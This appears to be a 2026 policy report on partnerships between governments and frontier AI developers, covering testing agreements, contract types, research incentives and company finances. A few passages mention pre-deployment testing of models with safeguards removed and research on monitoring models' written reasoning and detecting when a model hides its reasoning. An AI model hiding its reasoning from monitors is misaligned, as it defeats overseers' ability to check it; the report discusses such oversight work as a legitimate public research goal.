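# Partnerships between governments and AI companies outside ordinary procurement

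## What these partnerships are and how they differ from buying technology

In a partnership, a government and an AI company work together on something the government could not easily get through an ordinary purchase. Most of these companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An agency that wants an AI assistant for its staff can buy a licence to use a finished product on agreed terms, and this is enough for much government work. But a licence covers only what the company already sells, and governments now want some things from these companies that are not for sale.

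The clearest example is access to an unreleased model. A government that worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons wants to learn what a new model can do before its release, through testing called pre-deployment evaluation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions that no company offers to customers, with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could answer dangerous questions if it refuses them.

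Governments also want research that commercial demand would not lead companies to do. For example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, jointly developed a nuclear risk classifier (a program that sorts material by how dangerous it is). Probably no one else would have ordered one, and Anthropic probably could not have judged the danger without the agency's expertise.

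Classified work requires special versions of AI models, because an intelligence analyst can't use a model that refuses to process secret documents. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less often when handling classified information. Demand for AI in this area is large. In summer 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026, it expanded its classified AI work with eight companies, according to *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

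AI companies may also provide staff. Anthropic seeks to give Energy Department researchers access to its model, Claude, and a team of engineers who can connect it to scientific instruments and build tools for particular laboratories. Similarly, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to British government departments. Both statements are cautiously worded, and staff time is probably the item on this list that companies are slowest to promise.

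### Fixed prices, cost-plus and grants

Governments usually get things made through procurement contracts, under which they buy goods or services for their own use according to their standard purchasing rules. The American rules are the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Their current part on contract types, in the text known as the *FAR Overhaul*, divides most contracts by who pays when the work costs more than expected.

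In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the price at the start. Under the strictest form, the firm-fixed-price contract, the price does not change with the supplier's actual costs, so the supplier pays for any overrun and keeps any saving. This is the default in US purchasing. It works well when the agency can describe exactly what it wants and both sides can make a reasonable estimate of the cost.

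A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's allowable costs, meaning those the rules let it charge to the government, and adds a fee. The government bears most of the risk of an overrun. In the common textbook version, the fee is fixed however much the supplier spends. US law bans fees set as a percentage of cost, which would reward waste. The contract also has a ceiling, and a supplier that exceeds it without the contracting officer's approval does so at its own risk.

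Suppose a company expects to spend $10 million building a tool for an agency. The agency could agree to pay a fixed price of $11 million, or to cover the company's costs up to $10 million and add a $1 million fee.

| What the tool really costs | Fixed price of $11 million | Cost plus a $1 million fee |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Government pays $11 million; company makes $3 million | Government pays $9 million; company makes $1 million |
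| $14 million | Government pays $11 million; company loses $3 million | Government pays $15 million, if it approves the extra spending; company makes $1 million |

If the government will not approve the extra $4 million, the company can stop at the ceiling and leave the tool unfinished. Otherwise, the cost-plus company makes its $1 million whether the work goes well or badly, so it has little reason to assign its best people. Neither column includes what the company could have earned by using the same engineers and computing power for other work.

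US agencies may not use cost-plus contracts to buy commercial products, so these contracts are an option only when an agency wants something that is not already on the market. Under an executive order of April 2026, an agency head must also approve large contracts that are not fixed-price. The threshold is $100 million at the Defense Department and $10 million at most civilian agencies, and research and development contracts are exempt.

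A government gives a grant to support work of public value, not to buy a product for its own use. The recipient is typically a university. The award is normally a set amount with no profit in it, so the recipient bears the risk of an overrun. If a project with a $10 million grant costs $14 million, the recipient must find the other $4 million or do less.

### Where buying ends and partnership begins

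In this report, a partnership is an arrangement in which both sides contribute something, or in which payment depends on results, ownership or future demand rather than effort. This definition is narrower and more useful than the one in press releases, where the word covers almost any deal, including plain sales.

Partners can contribute computing credits, model access, data, land or staff time as well as money, and these in-kind contributions can turn what looks like a purchase into a partnership. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is leasing a supercomputer called Lux under a partnership with the chipmaker AMD. A lease alone would be ordinary procurement, but the laboratory also operates the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. One of the laboratory's directors described the deal to GovCIO Media as "a true co-investment model" (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry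 Partnership Model*, 2026).

The half of the definition about payment is too broad if taken literally, because a fixed-price contract for 5,000 laptops also pays for a result. That contract differs from a prize, for example, in how much the parties know when they sign. The purchasing rules recommend a firm fixed price where the agency can specify the product clearly and establish a fair price at the outset. With a prize, nobody may yet know whether the thing can be made. Fixed prices also do not always buy results. US agencies can use a fixed-price contract that pays for a stated level of effort over a stated period, usually on a research question, and they receive a report on whatever the effort found.

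Some procurement contracts resemble partnerships. Incentive contracts, for example, raise or lower the supplier's profit according to its performance, which is much of what a partnership tries to do. They still count as procurement because the government is buying for its own use under its standard rules.

The memorandum of understanding (MOU) causes the most confusion of these. It is a written statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no duty to pay or deliver. The British government's MOU with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months and includes priority access to frontier models for the government's AI Security Institute. But it is voluntary and not legally binding, creates no financial commitments, and gives the company no advantage or disadvantage in future competitions for government business. In the United States, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department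 of Energy* (2025) describes the company's MOU as a framework for sharing information and a path to possible follow-on agreements, which would set the terms for specific projects.

Counting MOUs is a poor way to measure cooperation because signatories can differ widely in how much they work with the government. Twenty-four organisations had signed one with the Energy Department by 18 December 2025. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some had active projects with the department or its laboratories, while others had expressed interest in reply to a request for information.

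An MOU may or may not come with a serious arrangement. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a second British memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications. It also names the first research topics, including how to monitor the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Companies sometimes deliver what they agree to in an MOU, even though nobody can force them to.

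### Five families of arrangement

The serious arrangements fall into five families, and a few of the terms need defining. An other transaction is a US agreement that is legally not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan, so most standard purchasing rules do not apply to it. It often uses milestone payments, which are fixed sums the government pays when it accepts a defined result, regardless of what the work cost. An advance market commitment is one kind of purchase promise. It is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if the product meets a set standard. Public investment usually means an equity stake, or part-ownership of a company through its shares.

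| Family | What the government contributes | What the company contributes | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements | Evaluators, secure facilities and knowledge of threats | Unreleased models and staff time | The company risks leaks and delay; the government risks losing access if the company walks away |
| Other transactions with milestone payments | A fixed sum for each accepted result | Development work, and sometimes its own money | The company bears overruns and missed milestones; the government may pay for early steps that lead nowhere |
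| Joint research and shared facilities | Laboratory staff, data, land, power or computing | Models, chips, engineers or computing | Each side bears the loss of what it put in |
| Prizes and purchase promises | Money that it owes only on success | The whole cost of development until then | Mostly the company; the government may have set the wrong target |
| Public investment and ownership | Capital or public assets | A share of ownership and future profits | Both lose if the venture loses value |

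Actual deals mix these families of partnership. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that set up the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, provides for joint research agreements, shared use of government facilities and prize competitions within that one programme.

### What every partnership has to settle

Anyone designing a partnership in any of these families has to work out why the company would join, who controls the result, and how the public can tell whether it worked.

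Companies can mostly refuse these partnerships. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. A deal therefore has to be worth at least as much to the company as refusing it, which economists call the participation condition. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list things that might persuade companies to take part, including help with security, payment, less bureaucracy, computing power, good data, patriotism and legal requirements. Their list concerns a much more centralised project, in which the US government absorbs private developers,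 and they offer it as examples for a research question that they leave open. It is a reasonable starting point, but it does not show that any of these inducements works.

Control can mean owning an invention, deciding who may see the data or deciding what the model will refuse to do. For inventions, the Genesis Mission order requires the Energy Secretary to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the current name of the Defense Department) covers how the models are used. The company keeps full discretion over its safety systems, supplies its models through the cloud and has its own security-cleared staff involved. These terms give the government a capable tool that the company can still adjust. If a company gives them up, its model may be used for work the company would have refused.

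The record so far suggests that the public will struggle to judge these partnerships. The Genesis Mission order requires a yearly report to the President on the outcomes of its partnerships, but it does not require the report to be published. The Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News ran. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reports that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. There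 are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers, and companies will not share unreleased models with an office that leaks. These reasons justify withholding the technical details of a test much more than the terms on which the government and the company agreed to hold it.

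## Why ordinary contracts and large awards may not attract frontier developers

Many technology companies avoided US defence work long before governments wanted access to frontier AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 12 innovative companies that did not usually work with the Defense Department. GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) sorts what deterred them into six groups, none of which is about the size of the contracts: the complexity of the department's process, long contracting timelines, contract terms that only a government uses, worries about intellectual property, unstable budgets and inexperienced contracting staff.

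Twelve interviews cannot show how common these complaints are, and a company that wants easier rules has a reason to exaggerate. The rules have also changed a good deal since the interviews. In December 2025, Congress used its annual defence policy law to relax several accounting requirements. Earlier that year, the government began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that virtually all agencies have adopted the new text as a temporary departure from the old regulation. By September 2026, the council in charge of the rewrite had proposed eight of the 12 sets of rules that would make the new text permanent. A company that signs a contract now works mostly under that text, which could still change.

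### The obstacles, from bid to renewal

A company has to spend money on a bid before it earns anything. One company that GAO interviewed had compared two of its bids for similar products. The defence proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while the commercial one took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. This is one company's own study, but a typical gap a tenth as large would still matter. Frontier developers may also release several models in a year, so the model in a proposal could be out of date before work begins.

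The rewrite may shorten this process but keeps the main steps. According to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026), agencies must still hold a full and open competition or justify not holding one. Redstone, a consultancy that advises government contractors, considers the changes extensive for contracting officers but "not as impactful as one might have hoped" for companies.

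The company then needs accounts that the government can check. Commercial companies often track spending by product or team, but a supplier on a cost-plus contract must show which costs belong to that contract. This is awkward for an AI developer whose computing clusters run training, experiments and customer requests in the same week. On larger contracts, the supplier must also follow the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how it measures its costs and divides them among contracts. The December 2025 law made this much less of a problem by raising the threshold for these standards from $2.5 million to $35 million. Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025) described the change while the bill was awaiting its final vote.

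The same law went further for "nontraditional" defence contractors. RSM's *When nontraditional becomes strategic* explains that a company qualifies if, in the past year, it has not worked on a defence contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards. By default, such a company no longer needs the Defense Department to approve its accounting system. OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify, because they mostly sell commercial products. McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) notes that the exemptions took effect immediately, but that most qualifying companies, and most of the contracting officers who should apply the exemptions, do not yet know about them. The exemptions cover only defence contracts, so they do not help a developer that works with the Energy Department.

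Certified cost data are more sensitive, because AI developers have good reason to keep some of their costs secret, such as the cost of a training run. A company that has to supply the data must show the government the costs behind its price and certify that the figures are accurate, complete and current. If the figures are wrong, the government can reduce the price afterwards. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), the requirement now starts at $10 million, up from $2.5 million, for defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026. Nontraditional contractors and sales of commercial products are exempt by default.

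Companies can also be exempt from the requirement when competition sets the price. The law firm Miller & Chevalier points out that Congress has loosened this exemption, which used to require at least two viable bids. The exemption may still be of little use for frontier research, because an agency that wants to study one company's unreleased model has only one possible supplier.

Most negotiated contracts above a modest size, though not purchases of commercial products, include a standard audit clause that lets the government examine the supplier's records. The rewrite keeps this clause. When the government cancels a contract early, the proposed rules would let the contracting officer decide whether to audit the company's claim for its costs. The old rules required an audit above a certain value. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), says this change saves months on low-risk claims.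 But supervision of cost-plus work is becoming stricter. Agencies must now appoint an official to monitor the supplier's performance and cost controls, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026).

Even a company that accepts all this can earn only a limited profit from a cost-plus contract. The statutes that ban fees set as a percentage of actual cost also cap the fixed fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work. A research contract with an estimated cost of $50 million can carry a fee of at most $7.5 million. These caps apply only to cost-plus contracts with a fixed fee. An agency can tie the fee to performance instead, but it must then define good performance.

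The company may also have costs that the government will not repay. *Warfighting at Warp Speed Part 3*, by the law firm PilieroMazza, lists lobbying, entertainment and interest among the usual examples. Interest matters most for a frontier developer, which may borrow heavily to build data centres. Nontraditional defence contractors may now be exempt from these cost rules too, although PilieroMazza warns that this does not let them charge for whatever they like.

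Problems with rights in technical data are harder to solve by raising a threshold. Under the defence statute, the government generally gets unlimited rights to technical data about an item if it paid for all of the development. The company can restrict the data if it paid for everything itself, and the two sides negotiate if both paid. Defence regulations treat software in much the same way. A frontier model that a company trained at its own expense and then adapted with public money probably counts as jointly funded, so a small government contribution could raise questions about who may use a very expensive asset.

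The proposed rules would help mainly with finished products. The government would get only the rights in the commercial software licence it bought. In FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026), the head of a technology trade group welcomes this change but says the treatment of software with mixed funding still needs work. Uncertainty would therefore remain over mixed-funding software, where it would matter most to a research partnership.

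Classified work also requires security clearances for both the company's facilities and its staff. To get a facility clearance, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared company, and the government checks whether foreign owners could influence the business. Individual clearances normally go only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The procurement rewrite gathers scattered security rules into one part of the regulation, but the clearance system has separate rules and remains in place.

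Once work begins, it depends on money that Congress usually has to renew each year. Fiscal year 2026 started with a 43-day government shutdown, according to LexBlog. A developer that reserves computing power for a three-year project may therefore have to keep paying for it while the agency waits for its budget. The government can also cancel a contract for its own convenience. Redstone reports that the proposed rules would cut the time a company has to submit its claim after a cancellation from a year to 90 days.

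Together, these rules are less of a barrier to defence work than they were when GAO held its interviews, because a nontraditional contractor can now avoid much of the special accounting. If developers still decline defence research, accounting is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Fixed prices, cost-plus and work that nobody can specify

Even under better rules, the agency would still have to choose a type of contract. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, developed the standard economic argument about this choice, based on private construction. A buyer can pay for a detailed design before work starts, but no design covers everything, and detailed designs cost more for complex projects. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to keep costs down, but it makes changes expensive because the two sides have to renegotiate the price each time. Under a cost-plus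 contract, the builder has little reason to save money, but the buyer can change the plan and pay for whatever the change costs.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that a fixed price would save $1 million through greater effort, but that a major change would cause $4 million of disputes and delay that a cost-plus contract would avoid. The fixed price is better if the chance of a major change is below 25 percent. For a simple warehouse, the chance might be 10 percent, so the expected cost of disputes and delay is $400,000. For a complicated hospital, it might be 50 percent, which makes the expected cost $2 million. The buyer could reduce the chance by paying for a better design, but a hospital is also harder to design completely. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

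Changing a contract can be expensive even in fairly routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts averaged about ten percent of the winning bid, much more than the distortions from bidders' private information and local market power. Paving is far easier to plan than AI research, so the percentage does not carry over, but it suggests that the cost of changes is too large to ignore.

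The theory seems to favour cost-plus contracts for AI research. For example, an agency might ask a developer to find a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning. Nobody can write a full specification for that work, because nobody knows what the answer will look like. A fixed-price contract would either require constant renegotiation or push the company towards the narrowest result that satisfied its terms. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 1999), an earlier draft of the same work, found that cost-plus is also better when finishing quickly is more valuable, which is often true in AI.

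But this conclusion is weaker for research than for construction, because research is harder for the buyer to check. A buyer who changes the plan for a hospital can still see whether the builder put up the walls. An agency that funds six months of unsuccessful research may be unable to tell whether the idea was bad or the company assigned its least useful people, and under a cost-plus contract it pays the same in either case.

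A larger difficulty is that the theory only covers which contract suits a buyer who already has a willing builder. A construction firm with idle crews may be happy to cover its costs and make a normal profit, but a frontier developer's engineers are unlikely to be idle. A cost-plus contract can repay an engineer's salary, but the company gives up more than that when the engineer leaves a commercial product unfinished. Cost-plus may therefore be the right way to manage unpredictable research and still fail to persuade the company to take the work.

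The current US policy of preferring fixed prices makes an exception for research and development, which is consistent with the theory. The policy may still affect projects that combine research with other work. According to the National Law Review article, agencies are likely to split projects into separately priced parts so that they can fix more of the prices. Fixing prices makes sense for tasks such as installing software, but much less for the research itself.

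Van Lier, in *Government AI adoption*, proposes a more fundamental change to the contract. He argues that a highly specified contract creates "an illusion of accountability" because the risks of an AI system often become clear only in use. He would have contracts set out how the parties will make decisions and share responsibility, so that they can adjust the work as they learn. He is writing about public services that adopt AI tools, and he describes work in progress, not results. The problem he identifies is probably worse in frontier research, but such a contract also needs officials who understand the work well enough to make those decisions.

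### What happened when the Air Force stopped specifying

The best evidence on how narrowly a government should define the research it funds comes from the US Air Force's programme for small businesses. In its traditional competitions, the Air Force asked for specific technologies, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018, it added "Open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two.

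They compared companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff for winning an award, a method called regression discontinuity design. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the resulting ranking determined who won. Companies close to the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be less reliable, because the winners probably had better proposals to begin with. The full data covered 21,365 proposals from 6,701 companies between 2003 and 2019. The main analysis followed 2,283 companies that applied in 2017–19, and had never won an award from the programme before, until early 2023.

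| Later outcome | Effect of winning an Open award, in percentage points | Effect relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | 178% |
| Any patent | +8.9 | 79% |
| Highly original patent | +7 | 194% |

Winning one of the tightly specified competitions had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did raise a company's chance of winning another award from the same small-business programme. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in, because the Air Force kept funding companies that became good at winning awards but produced little that anyone else adopted.

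Open competitions probably worked at least partly because of the freedom they gave companies, not only because of which companies applied. They attracted younger companies and fewer with previous defence contracts, but Howell and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the companies being young or small. It also appeared among companies that had previously applied to the traditional competitions. Within the traditional programme, awards on less specific topics did increase patenting.

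In *SBTC Comments on AFWERX Papers* (2022), the Small Business Technology Council, a trade group, objected that an earlier draft did not compare the Open programme with the successful traditional one. That objection does not apply to the later version, which estimates the effects of both programmes together. However, Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research. Some of the outcomes are also commercial, such as patents and venture capital investment, which are signs of innovation but do not show that the military got something useful. The later defence contracts are better evidence of that.

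The study's explanation for its results may be its most useful part for frontier developers. Companies in the Open programme could adapt technology they were already developing for private customers to military use. A successful first award could also show investors that a very large customer was interested. The first reason probably applies to a frontier developer, which would give up less by extending its own research than by starting an unrelated project. The second probably does not, because a company that can already raise billions of dollars has little need for a small award to impress investors. The study covers only small businesses and unclassified projects, and every company in it had chosen to apply, so it provides little evidence about how to persuade a large company that would rather do other work.

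### Why a larger award may not help

An agency can attract a developer by offering more money if the company is short of money. A start-up with ten employees, for example, can use a large award to hire ten more. But if a frontier developer already buys as many advanced chips as it can get, an award does not increase the supply of chips or of the few people who know how to train the most capable models. In the short run, the company has to move chips and people from other work or outbid someone else for them.

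Money can ease these limits over several years. Chipmakers can expand production, universities can train more researchers, and a company may build an extra data centre if it has a reliable customer for it. But a promise of future funding is worth less if Congress may change its mind next year, and an agency that wants help this year cannot wait for a data centre to be built.

A larger contract can attract a company that stays away because of the fixed costs of working with a government, such as paperwork. Suppose a company would spend $3 million on a bid and could not recover the money. On a $10 million research contract, the highest permitted fee would be $1.5 million, so the company would lose money even if it were certain to win. On a $100 million contract, the fee could reach $15 million, which would make the bid worthwhile.

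Larger contracts bring more paperwork. A $9 million defence contract is below the threshold for certified cost data, while a $40 million contract is above the thresholds for both certified data and the Cost Accounting Standards. Without an exemption, a company that accepts the larger contract could have to give the government much more access to its accounts. Large awards also attract attention from competitors, journalists and members of Congress, and the company may have to defend the work to employees and customers who would not have noticed a small project. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models shows that a government can become a difficult partner after a deal is signed.

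### The case that ordinary contracts work

There is a good argument that this exaggerates the problem. Companies' actions are often better evidence than what they tell interviewers, and frontier developers have been eager to work with the US government. In summer 2025, four of them accepted the Pentagon's large awards, and some also offered their products to federal agencies for almost nothing. *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* (Shadid, 2025) reports that OpenAI charged an agency $1 a year for ChatGPT Enterprise, and that Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price. Google charged $0.47 for Gemini for Government. Companies would be unlikely to offer such low prices if they found government business too troublesome.

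Shadid explains these prices as an investment. Once officials build their work around a product, their agency may find it hard to switch, and the company can raise the price. He compares this with the growth of Palantir, a data analysis company that began with small pilot projects and later signed a ten-year contract with the US Army worth about $10 billion. He puts the federal contracts of the rocket company SpaceX at about $22 billion. Both companies became very valuable partly by working through the procurement system. A frontier developer could reasonably hope to do the same, and government approval might also reassure its private customers.

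The low prices could give companies a lasting foothold in government, which appealed to the companies and worried some critics. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argued that agencies could become dependent on a few suppliers and lose control of sensitive data. Both groups may have overestimated how secure a foothold would be. Anthropic had a dollar deal and a defence award, yet the Pentagon later left it out of its expanded classified work. Shadid expected the real test in August and September 2026, when agencies would decide whether to continue after the first year. Renewals close to the commercial price would support the theory that companies were buying future sales, while the deals would look more like expensive advertising if agencies left when the discount ended.

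These cases are strong evidence that developers will sell governments existing products. Providing a ChatGPT licence requires support staff and some computing power, but OpenAI had developed the product for other customers anyway. In contrast, researchers who spend a year on a nuclear safety problem for a government cannot spend that year improving ChatGPT. A company could therefore sensibly sell the licence for a dollar and refuse the research contract at a much higher price.

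SpaceX and Palantir show that public money can pay for new technology, but governments were natural early customers for rockets and intelligence software, so neither company had to abandon a larger commercial business to serve them. Some of SpaceX's important early NASA funding also came through agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. Their experience is more relevant to a start-up that wants to build its business around public work than to a developer with hundreds of millions of private users.

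Research on procurement comes closer to the harder problem of persuading developers to divert researchers and computing power from their next model, but it concerns other kinds of company. GAO asked about both selling products to the military and developing them further for military use, and its published findings do not separate the two. Howell and colleagues studied research and development by small businesses, and Bajari and Tadelis wrote about construction. Adapting an existing model for classified work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, falls between a sale and a research project because it takes skilled staff but starts from a finished product. Developers' willingness to do that is encouraging, but it does not show that an ordinary contract would persuade them to divert resources from their next model.

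## Working out what a company gives up and what could make it join

A frontier developer that moves researchers and chips to a government project loses whatever they would have produced for the company. The participation condition sets that loss, along with the deal's other costs, against everything the company gains:

P + B ≥ C + M + R

- P is the payment, including any costs the government repays and any fee.
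- B is the value of non-cash benefits, such as data or help with security, measured by what the company would pay for them.
- C is the direct cost of the computing power, staff and other resources that the project uses.
- M is the forgone commercial margin, or the profit the company would have made from the best other use of those resources.
- R is the expected cost of delay, disclosure and dispute. For each of these, it is the chance of the problem multiplied by the loss if it happens.

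Together, C and M equal the commercial revenue the company turns down. M is what remains of that revenue after the company has paid for the resources, so adding the two does not count the same money twice.

### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a project uses $200 million of computing power and staff, and the government repays that cost plus a 10 percent fee, so the company earns $20 million. If it had used the same resources for its own customers, it would have earned $300 million on revenue of $500 million. Leaving aside non-cash benefits and risks, the company is $280 million better off if it refuses.

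A 5 percent chance of a dispute that would cost the company $400 million adds $20 million in expected cost, widening the gap to $300 million. To close the original $280 million gap with money alone, the government would have to pay a fee of 150 percent of the cost, ten times the legal limit on fixed fees for research.

The gap depends heavily on what the resources would otherwise have done.

| Change to the example | Result for the company, compared with refusing |
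|---|---|
| None | $280 million worse off |
| Half the resources would otherwise be idle | $130 million worse off |
| All would be idle, and the company could have avoided paying for them | $20 million better off |
| All would be idle, and the company has to pay for them anyway | $220 million better off |
| The research also adds $100 million to the value of the company's products | $180 million worse off |
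| The company can replace the resources for $300 million | $80 million worse off |

The fee alone is enough only if about 93 percent of the resources would have been idle. That could happen to computing power after a fall in demand, but good engineers are hardly ever idle. If the company has to pay for idle computing anyway, it would gain from almost any price, so an agency that repays the full cost pays far more than it needs to.

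A project can attract a company even if the commercial benefit is uncertain. For example, a one-in-five chance of an improvement worth $500 million is worth $100 million on average. An agency can raise that chance by letting the company choose research close to its own plans, but the public gets less for its money the closer the project is to work the company would have done anyway.

The last row of the table shows a limit on the loss. A company that can buy more computing power loses only the extra cost of replacing what it diverted, minus the fee. In this example, the extra cost is $100 million and the fee is $20 million. If the company cannot buy more at any price, it loses the whole margin.

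### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances suggest

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in the example's $20 million fee in less than three hours. It had also raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of its investor prospectus. Its stock market listing in November brought in about $81 billion more.

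OpenAI is in a weaker position. It told investors that its revenue had risen by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its adjusted losses widened, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and it remains far from profitable. The Guardian reported on 4 December, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase sales since September. OpenAI may therefore value public money more than Anthropic does, although a $20 million fee would make little difference to either.

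Computing power is much scarcer than cash, at least for Anthropic. Its prospectus calls the market for computing power "intensely competitive". Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors that could put their own needs first, as Forlini notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). By October, Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from all three, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

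When capacity runs short, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive computing elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. It seems to have done at least some of this. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs more than its long-term supply. These purchases contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by the analyst Nick Patience, 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT. Some of those limits come from the plan a customer chose, so the survey probably overstates the shortage of computing capacity.

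Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough check on the example's $300 million margin. The answer varies enormously with what the project displaces.

| What a $200 million project displaces | Figures from 2026 | Profit forgone |
|---|---|---|
| An average slice of the whole business, including research and staff | 10 percent adjusted operating margin in the first half | About $22 million |
| An average slice of all computing | $11.6 billion of revenue on $5.6 billion of computing in the second quarter | About $214 million |
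| Capacity that serves customers | $16.3 billion of revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs in the first half | About $1.2 billion |

The operating margin comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026), and the serving costs come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). On the first measure, a 10 percent fee almost matches what Anthropic earns from its ordinary business, so it would give up little by joining. But that measure includes the cost of developing future models and leaves out what those models will earn. The third measure is more accurate if the company has to turn customers away this month to make room for the project. All three measures are averages, but a sensible company would give up its least valuable work first.

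That work would probably be research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing and infrastructure alone, but in both accounts research takes most of the computing. Nobody outside the company can say how much a delayed experiment hurts it. Anthropic seems to think the harm is large, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

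The shortage may not last. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion of that due before September 2027. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value, but its customers can often leave with little or no notice. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put his company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though that figure is now a year old.

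If demand is lower than expected, these companies could have a lot of computing power that they must pay for and cannot sell. An agency whose research can wait might therefore do best to agree now on terms for using spare capacity later, though it would still have to compete for researchers.

### What a government can offer besides money

Because the gap is so hard to close with a fee, a government has to look for benefits worth more to the company than they cost the public. It must also be allowed to provide them, and the details given here on what is allowed are for the United States.

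Extra computing power is the obvious thing to offer a company. In the example, a dollar of computing brings in $2.50 of revenue, so free computing that would normally cost $112 million would close the $280 million gap, but only for a company that cannot buy more. Energy Department laboratories can share their machines under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and facilities but no money. But these machines exist for public research, and a company's use of them leaves less time for other scientists. Companies that want to keep their results private normally have to pay the full cost of using the laboratories' shared facilities. Government computing therefore makes sense for the joint project but is a poor source of general capacity for a company's business.

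Electricity is even harder for an agency to provide. Utilities and state regulators control most grid connections, and federal law gives public bodies and cooperatives first claim on much of the power from federal dams. If a large data centre gets power before new supply is available, other customers' bills may rise as a result.

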